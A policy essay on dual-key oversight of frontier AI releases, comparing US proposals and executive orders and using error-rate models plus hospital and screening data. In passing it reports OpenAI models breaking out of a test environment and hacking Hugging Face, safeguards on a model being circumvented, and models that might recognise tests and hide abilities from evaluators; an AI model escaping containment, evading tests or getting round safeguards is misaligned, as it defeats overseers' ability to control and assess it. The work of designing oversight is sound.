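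An evaluator who works inside the developer with continuing access can notice that staff have skipped a test or started using a risky model internally, which an evaluator who visits at fixed intervals can miss. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, who praises Anthropic's bill for keeping evaluators in place continuously and giving them better access to information. Bullock also thinks the bill's access rules conflict with the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans, including companies, from unreasonable government searches.

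ARI applies the idea to government staff. It proposes a permanent team to oversee developers, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, and separate teams to test the models. The testing teams can find that a model crossed a threshold and the developer did not respond, while the oversight team can find that the developer never ran a test.

Examiners who spend years inside a company may come to share its outlook or hope to work for it. ARI would therefore rotate the teams and restrict job moves between examiners and developers. The drawback of rotation is that each new team needs time to learn how the developer works.

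### A civilian agency

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, is the obvious civilian candidate. It already tests models that developers submit voluntarily, and continues to do so under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. It earns nothing from a release, so it lacks a company's financial incentive to approve one. Its officials may be too cautious, though, because the public will blame them for a disaster but may never notice the benefits of a model they delayed.

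CAISI's budget is $15 million, while a developer can come under Anthropic's framework by spending $1 billion a year on research. Sexton considers CAISI's budget too small for systematic testing and wants at least $100 million a year. Khan adds that the government currently lacks the model access, testing methods and specialised staff it would need, though it could acquire them.

Speed is also a problem. Sexton contrasts AI developers, which release models every few months, with the Food and Drug Administration, which can take years to approve a product. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, would prevent such delays by limiting CAISI's power. The agency would have to evaluate the most capable models before release and could recommend safeguards, but could not approve or block anything. If it missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware,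 the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan, who annotated OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision, points out that this requirement has force only to the extent that CAISI can keep up. Congress could weaken it by cutting the agency's budget, without changing the law. OpenAI partly anticipates this problem by proposing that the requirement begin only after CAISI has enough expertise and capacity.

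An agency that depends on companies for expertise may also come to serve their interests, which political scientists call regulatory capture. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers, academics and others on ways to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development. Khan warns that the most technically capable party can keep influencing a body that updates its own standards. She notes that US administrative law already offers some protection by requiring agencies to invite public comment and explain each change when they revise binding rules.

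Established companies can also benefit from rules that are too expensive for newcomers. Khan compares compulsory audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier. The FRONTIER Act reduces this burden by requiring licensed evaluators only for developers that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The bill lets officials raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so they could not extend the requirement to smaller companies if dangerous models became cheaper to build.

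### An intelligence agency

Intelligence agencies may know things that civilian testers cannot, such as which software flaws foreign hackers are already exploiting. OpenAI's blueprint would have national security agencies lend staff to CAISI and give it data on cyberattacks and on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Sexton also wants evaluators to consult the intelligence agencies, because classified information could change their judgment of whether a model is safe to release. Khan cautions that the necessary security clearances and data-sharing arrangements do not yet exist in usable form, and thinks setting them up may be harder than gathering the intelligence.

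An intelligence agency has conflicting interests in whether a model is released. Staff who defend government networks may want to restrict a model that finds software flaws, while colleagues who break into foreign networks may want to use it themselves. With a veto, the agency could keep the most capable models from everyone else while still using them. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because the agency could justify its refusal with evidence that neither the developer nor the public is allowed to see.

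This concentration of power is one reason to give private evaluators a larger role. Sexton cites Dean Ball's argument in *The Economist* that they could combine oversight with the private sector's need for profit. Sexton adds that they could protect decisions from White House overreach. But private companies have more trouble getting classified information than a government agency does.

None of the main proposals names an intelligence agency as a keyholder. Such an agency can still advise by giving evidence to a civilian agency or, in a closed hearing, to a judge. But if nobody else can check that evidence, the intelligence agency in effect makes the decision. Whoever holds the key therefore needs staff with security clearance who can question the evidence.

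### A court

A judge has no stake in a model's success and can issue orders that bind both a company and the government. But judges rarely know much about AI and have to rely on the evidence the two sides present. In a dispute over a frontier model, the developer will often have more experts and better data than the agency.

A full court case can take years, but a judge can issue a temporary order much sooner. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, compares the court's role in his company's bill to its role in urgent workplace safety cases. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Cimino's defence and notes that in such cases a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. But thezvi objects to the comparison because workplace dangers are limited, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may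 be impossible to undo.

Different courts may also reach different conclusions. In February 2026 the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon. The company filed two lawsuits alleging unlawful retaliation, and the administration defended the ban as a lawful national security measure. MeriTalk reports that a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction, while an appeals court in Washington declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions.

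According to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic's bill would avoid such conflicts by sending every request to halt a model to one federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. But the whole system would then depend on that court's attitude.

Courts could also become keyholders without a new law. thezvi mentions that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for a court order barring further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist. If a judge granted it, the court would control a stage of development that most proposals leave to the company.

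### How the American proposals assign the keys

The six main proposals differ most in who can block a model.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a model | Who decides a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | The developer and at least one independent evaluator | An agency, either directly or through a court | A court |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October, as Rijo describes it | The developer and outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The federal court in Washington |
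| OpenAI's blueprint, June | CAISI before release; certified assessors periodically | Only the developer | The developer, which must publish its response to CAISI's findings |
| ARI's blueprint | Government examiners, later with private evaluators | Senior officials for 72 hours, or longer if they go to court | A court |
| Sexton's memo for Third Way, August | CAISI or licensed private evaluators | CAISI, or a system based on private evaluators | Left open |
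| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed private evaluators | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | The Secretary in the first instance |

Only Sexton's memo would require each new frontier model to be approved before public release. He criticises the FRONTIER Act for leaving this out. Under that bill, an evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, even during development, but a model can be released without approval if nobody objects.

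ARI's blueprint favours caution in a deadlock. If the developer and the regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI thinks the developer should halt further development or deployment until they settle the question. Under OpenAI's blueprint, by contrast, the developer may proceed even if an evaluation is unfinished.

More proposals were circulating in Congress by the autumn, including the AI Kill Switch Act. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* mentions another, a Senate draft by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz on catastrophic risks.

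### Anthropic's bill step by step

The draft that became public in October is 37 pages long and unfinished. Rijo found that it had no sponsor, an empty findings section, and penalties that were still blank or in brackets. One of its provisional titles was the Artificial Intelligence Evaluation, Governance, and Incident Safety (AEGIS) Act. The text does not mention Anthropic, but a company spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the proposals in Anthropic's June framework.

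To start the process, an evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would assess the developer and its frontier models every 180 days. If it found an "imminent enumerated risk", it would have to inform the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. If a model gained a dangerous ability just after one assessment and the evaluator discovered it only in the next, the department might not receive the report until 183 days after the danger arose. An evaluator with continuing access could notice the problem sooner, and the bill would also require developers to report serious incidents.

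The Commerce Department would then have to decide whether it agreed and prepare a case. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* notes that officials could not shut down a model themselves, even after concluding that the danger was imminent, and would have to ask a federal district judge in Washington. Cimino says the aim is for the department to support its case with an independent evaluator's assessment.

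The judge could suspend the model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. A suspension could cover the developer's internal use as well as public access. thezvi, otherwise a harsh critic of the bill, calls this power over internal use a big improvement on earlier rules.

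The threshold covers harm that a model might cause, so the court could act before people die. But it excludes many serious events. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. thezvi argues that the incident fell below the threshold, even though any reasonable person would want the company to report it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading developers have disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

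Cimino replies that the threshold comes from existing California law and that it is probably time to reconsider it. He adds that the draft already requires developers to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. That requirement appears to cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face. But reporting an incident is a much smaller step than suspending a model, so the two don't need the same threshold.

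### Who has to agree before a model stops

Under Anthropic's bill, the developer could release a model on its own and withdraw it at any time. Stopping the model against the developer's wishes would require an evaluator to report the danger, the Commerce Department to go to court and a judge to issue an order. Because all three would have to act, these additional keys make a release harder to stop. If the evaluator missed the danger, the department would probably lack the evidence it needed. If the department did nothing or the judge was unconvinced, the model would keep running.

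The bill would also bar every other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. Cimino says it would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. If he is right, the Commerce Department might still force a model offline through export controls, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, without going to the judge. If the bill does prevent that use of export controls, the government would lose a power it has already used.

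The evaluator supplies the evidence, the department filters out weak cases and the judge guards against abuse. The same parties could act in a different order, and thezvi prefers that the judge review a suspension after it has started.

Under ARI's blueprint, senior officials could halt a model immediately but would need a court's agreement to suspend it for long. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked the court to extend it. If they did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, but only for a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

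The formula for unclear results can be used to compare the two approaches. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a day from a model, and all the revenue it loses counts as harm from a mistaken stop. A three-day stop costs $300 million, and a 45-day suspension costs $4.5 billion.

| Possible damage | Chance of damage that justifies 3 days | Chance of damage that justifies 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | More than 23% | More than 82% |
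| $100 billion | More than 0.3% | More than 4% |

Society's loss would differ from the developer's lost revenue, since many customers could switch to another model, while others might depend on this one. Even so, the example supports a low standard of proof for a brief emergency order and a higher one for a long suspension. Anthropic's bill, as reported, would apply its high threshold from the first day.

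Anthropic's own framework had offered stronger options. It suggested that in an emergency an agency might impose a temporary measure that would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. An agency could also prohibit a developer from deploying further models if the developer had skipped a required evaluation, used an unqualified evaluator or given the evaluator too little time or access. The ban would last until the developer had corrected the failure.

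This would have put much of the burden of proof on the developer, because missing evidence could delay its next release. The October draft instead requires the government to show an imminent catastrophe. The draft also differs greatly from what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, advocated in June. Turan (2026) reports that he compared frontier models to airplanes and wanted their release "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety" if they fell short of high standards.

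In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that critics made this point within days of the leak and that Anthropic agreed to revise the draft. Cimino conceded that the bar for stopping a model must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, but he maintained that such a substantial power needs protection against abuse.

### Political use of a veto

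The June order against Anthropic's models shows why a company might want that protection. According to Sexton, the government acted after another company found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. No systematic evaluation had found Fable 5 more dangerous than other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, Sexton says, but the government treated it very differently. He asks whether the administration was already inclined to punish Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon.

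The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June without explaining what had changed. Duncan (2026) describes a letter in which a bipartisan group of House members asked why the administration had imposed the restrictions and whether other companies should expect the same. Without published reasons, neither Congress nor the public could tell whether the decisions were based on safety or politics.

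Several proposals try to limit this discretion. Anthropic's framework would let an agency act only on listed violations, such as a finding by the developer or its evaluator that a deployed model poses a significant catastrophic risk. The agency could not rely on its own assessment of the danger. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could challenge its decisions in court through a fast procedure. ARI's proposal would also require officials to follow criteria set in law, and its system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

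Bullock thinks fear of political abuse might justify the weakest parts of Anthropic's bill. The bill gives the government far less power than the FRONTIER Act does to write rules and to shut models down in an emergency. Those are the powers a president could most easily use against a company he disliked. thezvi suspects Anthropic was protecting its business. He argues that the government can already force models offline, as it did in June, so a formal procedure with a quick right of appeal would be safer than leaving that power undefined.

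Restrictions on the government's power can prevent unjustified orders, but they don't make officials issue necessary ones. Under Anthropic's bill, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to stop a model. An administration friendly with a developer could protect a dangerous model by not filing a case, and without a case, no judge could review that choice.

Letting an evaluator or a state attorney general go to the same court would remove this dependence on one department, and the judge could still reject a weak case. Cimino has said that the revised bill will clarify that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models, but neither change would let a state ask for a suspension. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general sign up to receive some of the reports that go to the federal government, so they might at least learn of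 a danger that federal officials had chosen to ignore.

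## When two approvals are safer than one

A second keyholder makes a release safer only by refusing dangerous models that the first would have approved. How often this happens depends on how careful each keyholder is and how often the two make the same mistake. It also depends on the deadlock rule, because some rules let a release go ahead even if one keyholder objects or doesn't answer.

### Combined error rates

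Suppose a release needs approval from two keyholders, each of whom wrongly approves a share p of dangerous models. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve a dangerous model with probability p². When p is 10%, requiring the second approval cuts the share of dangerous models released from 10% to 1%.

Keyholders who rely on the same evidence or share a bias often go wrong together, which is called a common-cause error. A correlation, r, measures how strongly their mistakes coincide. It is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if the keyholders always make the same ones. Together they release this share of dangerous models:

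p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The formula follows if the second keyholder copies the first in a share r of cases and judges independently in the rest. Together they release r × p of the dangerous models through copied verdicts and (1 − r) × p² through independent ones, and the formula is the sum of the two. With p = 10% and r = 0.5, they release 5.5% of the dangerous models, so half of the second key's benefit is lost.

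The second key also blocks more harmless models, because either keyholder can refuse. If each wrongly refuses 10% of them, two independent keyholders approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and block 19%.

| Keyholders | Dangerous models released | Harmless models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two, independent | 1% | 19% |
| Two, r = 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| Two, r = 1 | 10% | 10% |

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two ways of organising people who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, as in dual-key approval. In a polyarchy, several decision-makers can each go ahead alone, so another can still approve a project that one rejects. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones.

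A country with several AI developers is a polyarchy, even if each company is strict, because any one of them can release a dangerous model. Suppose five developers build models with the same dangerous ability, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly releasing its own. The chance that at least one does so is 41%. If every release needed two independent approvals, each with the same 10% error rate, that chance would fall to about 5%. Adding a second approval at only one company would reduce it from 41% to about 35%.

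Whether a second key is worth having depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the earlier example of 20 models, 2 of them dangerous, adding an independent keyholder prevents 0.18 dangerous releases on average and blocks 1.62 more harmless models. The second key is therefore worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than nine times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. With r = 0.5, both numbers halve and the ratio stays at nine. Because a correlated keyholder changes fewer decisions, the effort of a second review is harder to justify.

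### How reliance on the other keyholder cancels the gain

These calculations assume that adding a keyholder does not change how carefully the first one works. But people who know that someone else is checking may put in less effort. If p rises from 10% to 30%, two independent keyholders release 9% of dangerous models, barely fewer than the 10% released by one careful keyholder. With r = 0.5, they release 19.5%, almost twice as many.

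If two keyholders err independently, each one's error rate has to rise from 10% to about 32% before the second key does harm. If their errors are correlated at r = 0.5, a rise to 17% is enough, so correlation and carelessness together are worse than either alone.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, described similar effects in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials rushed to deploy more guards at nuclear sites, and Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons, which he called common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

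In a common-mode error, one fault defeats several safeguards at once. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), an essay on Sagan's article, gives the example of the DC-10 airliner, which had spare hydraulic lines, but a single accident could damage them all. Social shirking is the loss of effort described above. Overcompensation means taking greater risks because a system seems safer. For example, a developer might train a more dangerous model because it believes an agency would catch any problem.

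Sagan's case is partly theoretical, and its strength depends on the numbers assumed. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined Sagan's model of shirking, in which one guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then 60% effective each and 84% effective together, but five are only 56% effective together, and six are useless. When Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduced the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value, five guards were about 92% effective together. He noted that no public data showed which version was closer to the truth.

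Adding a second guard helps in both versions, which suggests that shirking is a greater danger in long chains of approval than in a dual-key scheme. But both versions assume that the guards fail independently. If their failures had a correlation of 0.5, the two guards in Sagan's model would together be 72% effective, less than one guard alone. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) later simulated a simple security system in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

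Bunn also pointed out that a site with very few guards may be unable to apply a two-person rule to its critical tasks, so one corrupt guard could cause a catastrophe. A second keyholder protects against a bribed or threatened official in the same way, even if they catch few honest mistakes.

### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals provide much better data on double approval than nuclear sites do. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before one gives it to a patient. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required two nurses to check 3,563 of those doses, but they checked only 36 (1%) independently. For 92.5%, one nurse shared information that could influence the other.

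The required double checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. The estimated odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit is possible. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. They may have checked more attentively because they had a reason to ask for help, or the nurses who asked may have been more careful.

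Routine seems to be part of the problem. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, called the shared check "performative at best". Some nurses saw no point in repeating the whole procedure for a familiar patient whose dose had not changed. Reviewers of AI models could fall into the same habit if a developer sent them a minor update every few weeks.

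In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026) tested independent second checks in a simulation trial where 82 nurses checked medicines with planted errors. Nurses working alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs who checked separately caught 77.7%. If the nurses' mistakes had been independent, the pairs would have caught 88.6%. The shortfall corresponds to an r of about 0.5, although this figure reflects both shared blind spots and reduced effort.

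Results differed greatly by experience. Nurses with at least five years of experience caught 63.2% alone and 82.5% in pairs, which corresponds to an r of only about 0.2. Less experienced nurses caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. They also detected errors at a 26% higher rate when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. A weak agency might likewise catch fewer problems if it expects a capable partner to find them.

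Other trials have found larger gains. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018), nurses treated a simulated patient. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, reports in its summary *Independent double checks* that single checkers noticed a dosing error 9% of the time and pairs 33%. For a wrong vial, detection rose from 54% to 100%. Two people checking independently at the single-checker rates would have caught only 17% of the dosing errors and 79% of the wrong vials. Pairs may have exceeded those rates because they discussed what they saw, though chance could also explain part of the difference.

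Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, argues that hospitals should stop requiring double checks. She cites a children's intensive care unit in the United States that dropped them and saw no increase in errors over 40 months. She also objects to the time they take, since one hospital spent about 300 nursing hours a day on second checks. This objection is weaker for AI, because that hospital gives more than 3,000 doses a day, while a developer releases a frontier model every few months. The developer has time for two thorough reviews of each model, but the reviewers could still put in less effort, as Westbrook describes.

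### Evidence from breast screening

Breast screening is a closer match to a release decision, because in both, specialists look for a rare danger. In the Dutch programme, two radiologists examine each mammogram without seeing each other's verdict. If either suspects cancer, the woman returns for more tests, just as either keyholder can block a release under dual-key approval.

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 of these examinations. Doctors found 866 cancers at screening or in the following two years or so. The first reader caught 616 of them (71%), and the second caught another 82, bringing the total to 81%. False alarms also rose, from 23.4 to 28.7 per 1,000 examinations.

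If the two readers are equally skilled, these detection rates imply an r of about 0.54, close to the average in the nursing trial. The Dutch readers could not copy each other, so much of the correlation probably came from cancers that were hard for anyone to see. Keyholders' errors would also be correlated if a model recognised tests and hid a dangerous ability from both of them.

Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second helps. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) covers 1.1 million women in England, where some second readers could see the first reader's decision and others could not. When the first reader wanted more tests for a woman at her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they knew this and 69.8% if they did not. The paper also cites an earlier Dutch comparison in which screening caught 83% of cancers when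 the second reader was blinded and 76% when they were not, although blinding also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

The English readers were not randomly assigned to the two conditions, so differences between screening centres may explain part of the effect. Even so, the gap of five percentage points suggests that hiding the verdict removes only a small part of the agreement between experts looking at the same picture.

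### Keeping the keyholders independent

In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) divides related failures into two types, which need different remedies. In an induced failure, one part's failure causes another's, as when one keyholder approves a model because the other already has. In a common-external-cause failure, something outside damages both parts, as when two keyholders rely on the same faulty test.

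To guard against a faulty test, the two keyholders need separate evidence. An agency that only reads the developer's report will repeat any mistake in it, so it needs access to the model to run its own tests. Its methods should also differ from the developer's, because if both use the same questions, tools and number of attempts, they are likely to miss the same ability. But the two should not hide important facts from each other, because a keyholder who knows less will make more mistakes. They can share raw data and incident reports without sharing their conclusions.

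To prevent one keyholder from following the other, each should write down its verdict and reasons before seeing the other's. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, recommends the same order for medicines, with the second nurse comparing the prepared dose with the original prescription before looking at the first nurse's check. Keyholders could still benefit from discussion by exchanging reasons afterwards and revising their verdicts. If they keep the original versions, outsiders can later see how often one gave way to the other.

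Written instructions help if they are specific. ECRI describes a simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for medicines intended for another patient. Nurses caught 15% of these errors with a general checklist and 80% with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identity. Similarly, a reviewer who must state how many attempts the testers made at each dangerous task is more likely to notice weak elicitation than one who only confirms that testing was adequate.

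Funding the two keyholders separately, for example through a fund like the one ARI proposes, reduces a shared bias towards release. The argument for this is based on incentives, and no trials comparable to those on blinding support it. Separate budgets also help little if both keyholders recruit from the same few laboratories and share their assumptions.

A scheme's operators can test whether these precautions work. Bunn suggests using mock attacks on nuclear sites to measure how the number of guards affects their performance. He wants outside teams to design the exercises, because guards are unlikely to seriously consider that they might be shirking. For AI, an outside team could give both keyholders evidence with planted faults, such as a report that omits a failed safeguard, or a test model with a hidden ability. The share of faults that each keyholder misses estimates p, and the share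 that both miss estimates r. The keyholders must not know which cases are exercises, or they would be more careful than usual.

### What happens after a disagreement or no answer

The rule for handling disagreement can reverse the effect of a second key. If disagreement blocks a release, both keyholders have to approve, and the error rates are those calculated above. If a release can go ahead despite disagreement, one approval is enough, and the two error rates swap. The table compares these rules with a third, in which a tie-breaker as accurate as the keyholders settles disagreements. For r = 0.5, it assumes that all three people give the same verdict for a common reason in half of cases and judge independently in the rest.

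| If the keyholders disagree | Dangerous models released, r = 0 | Harmless models blocked, r = 0 | Dangerous models released, r = 0.5 | Harmless models blocked, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is blocked | 1% | 19% | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| The model is released | 19% | 1% | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| A third party decides | 2.8% | 2.8% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

Dual-key approval needs a separate rule for when a keyholder doesn't answer, because that keyholder may not have examined the model. For example, an understaffed agency might fail to answer in 30% of cases, whether or not the model is dangerous, and otherwise judge independently of the developer.

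| If the agency does not answer | Dangerous models released | Harmless models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Silence blocks | 0.7% | 43.3% |
| Silence consents | 3.7% | 16.3% |
| A substitute reviewer decides | 1% | 19% |

If a release is blocked until the agency responds, delay benefits rival developers and anyone who opposes the release. It may also suit officials, who avoid having to defend a decision. Delay hurts the developer, who will press for a quick answer, possibly by lobbying the agency's political superiors.

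If silence counts as consent, the developer benefits when the agency misses its deadline. It can submit thousands of pages shortly before the deadline or ask for several reviews at once. The agency is also most likely to run out of time on complicated models, which may be the dangerous ones. In that case the true figure would be higher than 3.7%. OpenAI's blueprint has the same weakness in its rule for missed deadlines.

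A better deadline would start only once the agency has the model and all the evidence it needs. The agency would have a few days to list anything missing, so it could not keep asking for more, and could extend the review once if it gave written reasons. If the deadline passed without a decision, the outcome could depend on whether the developer can undo the release. Silence might count as approval for a small preview, but publishing the weights would require explicit approval.

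Calling in a third party favors whichever side expects its support, since that side has little reason to compromise. The scheme should therefore appoint the tie-breaker before a dispute arises, or choose one at random from a list that both keyholders have accepted. The tie-breaker needs a deadline too. If it misses that deadline, the model should remain blocked, because otherwise either side could gain by delaying the tie-breaker.

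### Two-of-three voting

A tie-breaker turns dual-key approval into a vote in which two of three parties decide. The third party only has to act when the first two disagree, because its vote would otherwise make no difference. For three independent voters who each wrongly approve a share p of dangerous models, the share released is

3p² × (1 − p) + p³

With p = 10%, there is a 2.7% chance that exactly two of the three keyholders are wrong and a 0.1% chance that all three are, so the chance of approving a dangerous model is 2.8%. The chance of blocking a harmless model is the same, and both are well below the 10% error rate of a single keyholder. Dual-key approval makes the first error less likely but the second more likely.

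The result depends on how well the tie-breaker handles disputed cases, which are likely to be the hardest. Two independent keyholders disagree about 18% of dangerous models. If the tie-breaker wrongly approves 30% of those, the share of dangerous models released rises from 2.8% to 6.4%. If it does no better than a coin toss, the share is 10%, and the three parties together are no more accurate than one keyholder alone.

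English breast screening offers a practical test because a third reader or a group settles disagreements between the first two readers. Among women whose second reader was blinded in Cooper and colleagues' study, first readers would have recalled 5.09% and second readers 4.73%, but only 3.96% were recalled after arbitration. Cancer detection nevertheless rose to 0.88% of women, from 0.80% for first readers and 0.84% for second readers. Arbitration therefore reduced unnecessary recalls without reducing detection, though many centres used a group discussion instead of a single third vote.

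*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyses how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree. The best choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how much additional reviews cost. In the example of 20 models, requiring approval from both of two keyholders prevents 0.036 more dangerous releases than two-of-three voting, but blocks 2.9 more harmless models. Requiring both approvals is better only if a dangerous release does more than 81 times as much harm as blocking a harmless model.

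If blocking a model for a month costs $3 billion, requiring unanimity becomes better when a dangerous release would do more than $243 billion in damage. A pandemic started with a model's help could easily do more damage than that, while most cyberattacks would do less. A scheme could therefore use two-of-three voting for limited previews and require unanimous approval before anyone publishes the weights of a model with dangerous biological abilities.

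## Running a review before release

Keyholders can judge a model only after someone has examined it. A complete review before release has eight steps: notice, access, testing, findings, decision, conditions, staged release and appeal. The United States began reviewing frontier models in 2026 without publishing rules for most of these steps.

### The procedure step by step

Each step should produce a document, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether it took place.

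| Step | Document | Sign that the step has become a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A filing that identifies the model and the planned release date | The developer announces the launch before reviewers reply |
| Access | An agreement on versions, tools and staff support | Reviewers get only what customers will get |
| Testing | A test plan and a log of all attempts | Reviewers only repeat the developer's tests |
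| Findings | A signed report on abilities and safeguards | Reports never differ from the developer's own |
| Decision | An approval or refusal with reasons | Approval arrives before the findings |
| Conditions | A list of required changes, each with a retest | Nobody does the retests |
| Staged release | A schedule with a test for each widening of access | Access widens on the planned date whatever happens |
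| Appeal | A ruling based on the review's records | The ruling comes after a newer model has replaced the disputed one |

The notice has to specify the exact version of the model. Developers save many copies during training, and reviewers who are given an early one may be testing a weaker model than the public will get. The notice should also come before the developer has promised customers a release date, since every day of testing after that costs money and puts pressure on the reviewers to finish.

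Reviewers need to test the model both with and without its safeguards. Suppose a model completes 40% of simulated cyberattacks without safeguards, and the safeguards stop 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Testers who test only the protected version will measure a 2% success rate. A much weaker model with no safeguards could also score 2%. But the first model becomes 20 times as successful if someone gets around its safeguards or steals its weights, so it needs stricter conditions.

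The people who write the findings should not also make the decision. Testers can report that the safeguards failed in 3 of 200 attempts, and the keyholders can decide whether that failure rate is acceptable. An official who does both jobs may tone down the findings to support a decision already made.

A long run of approvals does not show that a review is a formality, because developers may fix problems before the decision. It is more suspicious if reviewers never ask for changes.

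### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after rejecting a stricter draft on 21 May. The Next Web reports that the draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review, and that Trump feared it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, describes the final 30-day limit as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

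The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the central decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects government networks. The director uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones are "covered frontier models". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would therefore not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

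Developers can ask whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom they select together with officials. Under the order's wording, a preview for trusted partners can follow the 30 days, so the public may have to wait longer. Some reports, including Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, instead describe this as 30 days before public release.

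The order provides for notice, access, testing and a first stage of release. It sets no rules for written findings, decisions or conditions, and officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Section 3(c) rules out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence. Under section 5(c), the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, so developers cannot appeal under it.

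NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order nonetheless lays the groundwork for mandatory reviews, because such reviews would need a government test of when a model has become dangerous. Lawyers advised developers to take the voluntary review seriously. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules.

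### The testing agreements with CAISI

The government was already testing models before the executive order. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examine their models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later signed similar agreements, which AI Law Wiki (2026) dates to 5 May 2026.

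The order gives the Commerce Department a consulting role but does not mention CAISI. Axios' *AI+ Government* cites an unnamed source who said CAISI had to take down its announcement of the new agreements while the White House was working on the order. CAISI still did the additional testing of GPT-5.6 a few weeks later, although the omission had seemed to reduce the centre's role.

Under these agreements, CAISI can test a model but cannot stop its release. The James Madison Institute sees that as an advantage, since the government can learn about a model's dangers without being able to block its release to extract political concessions. The disadvantage is that a developer can ignore the results.

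### A finished framework that stayed secret

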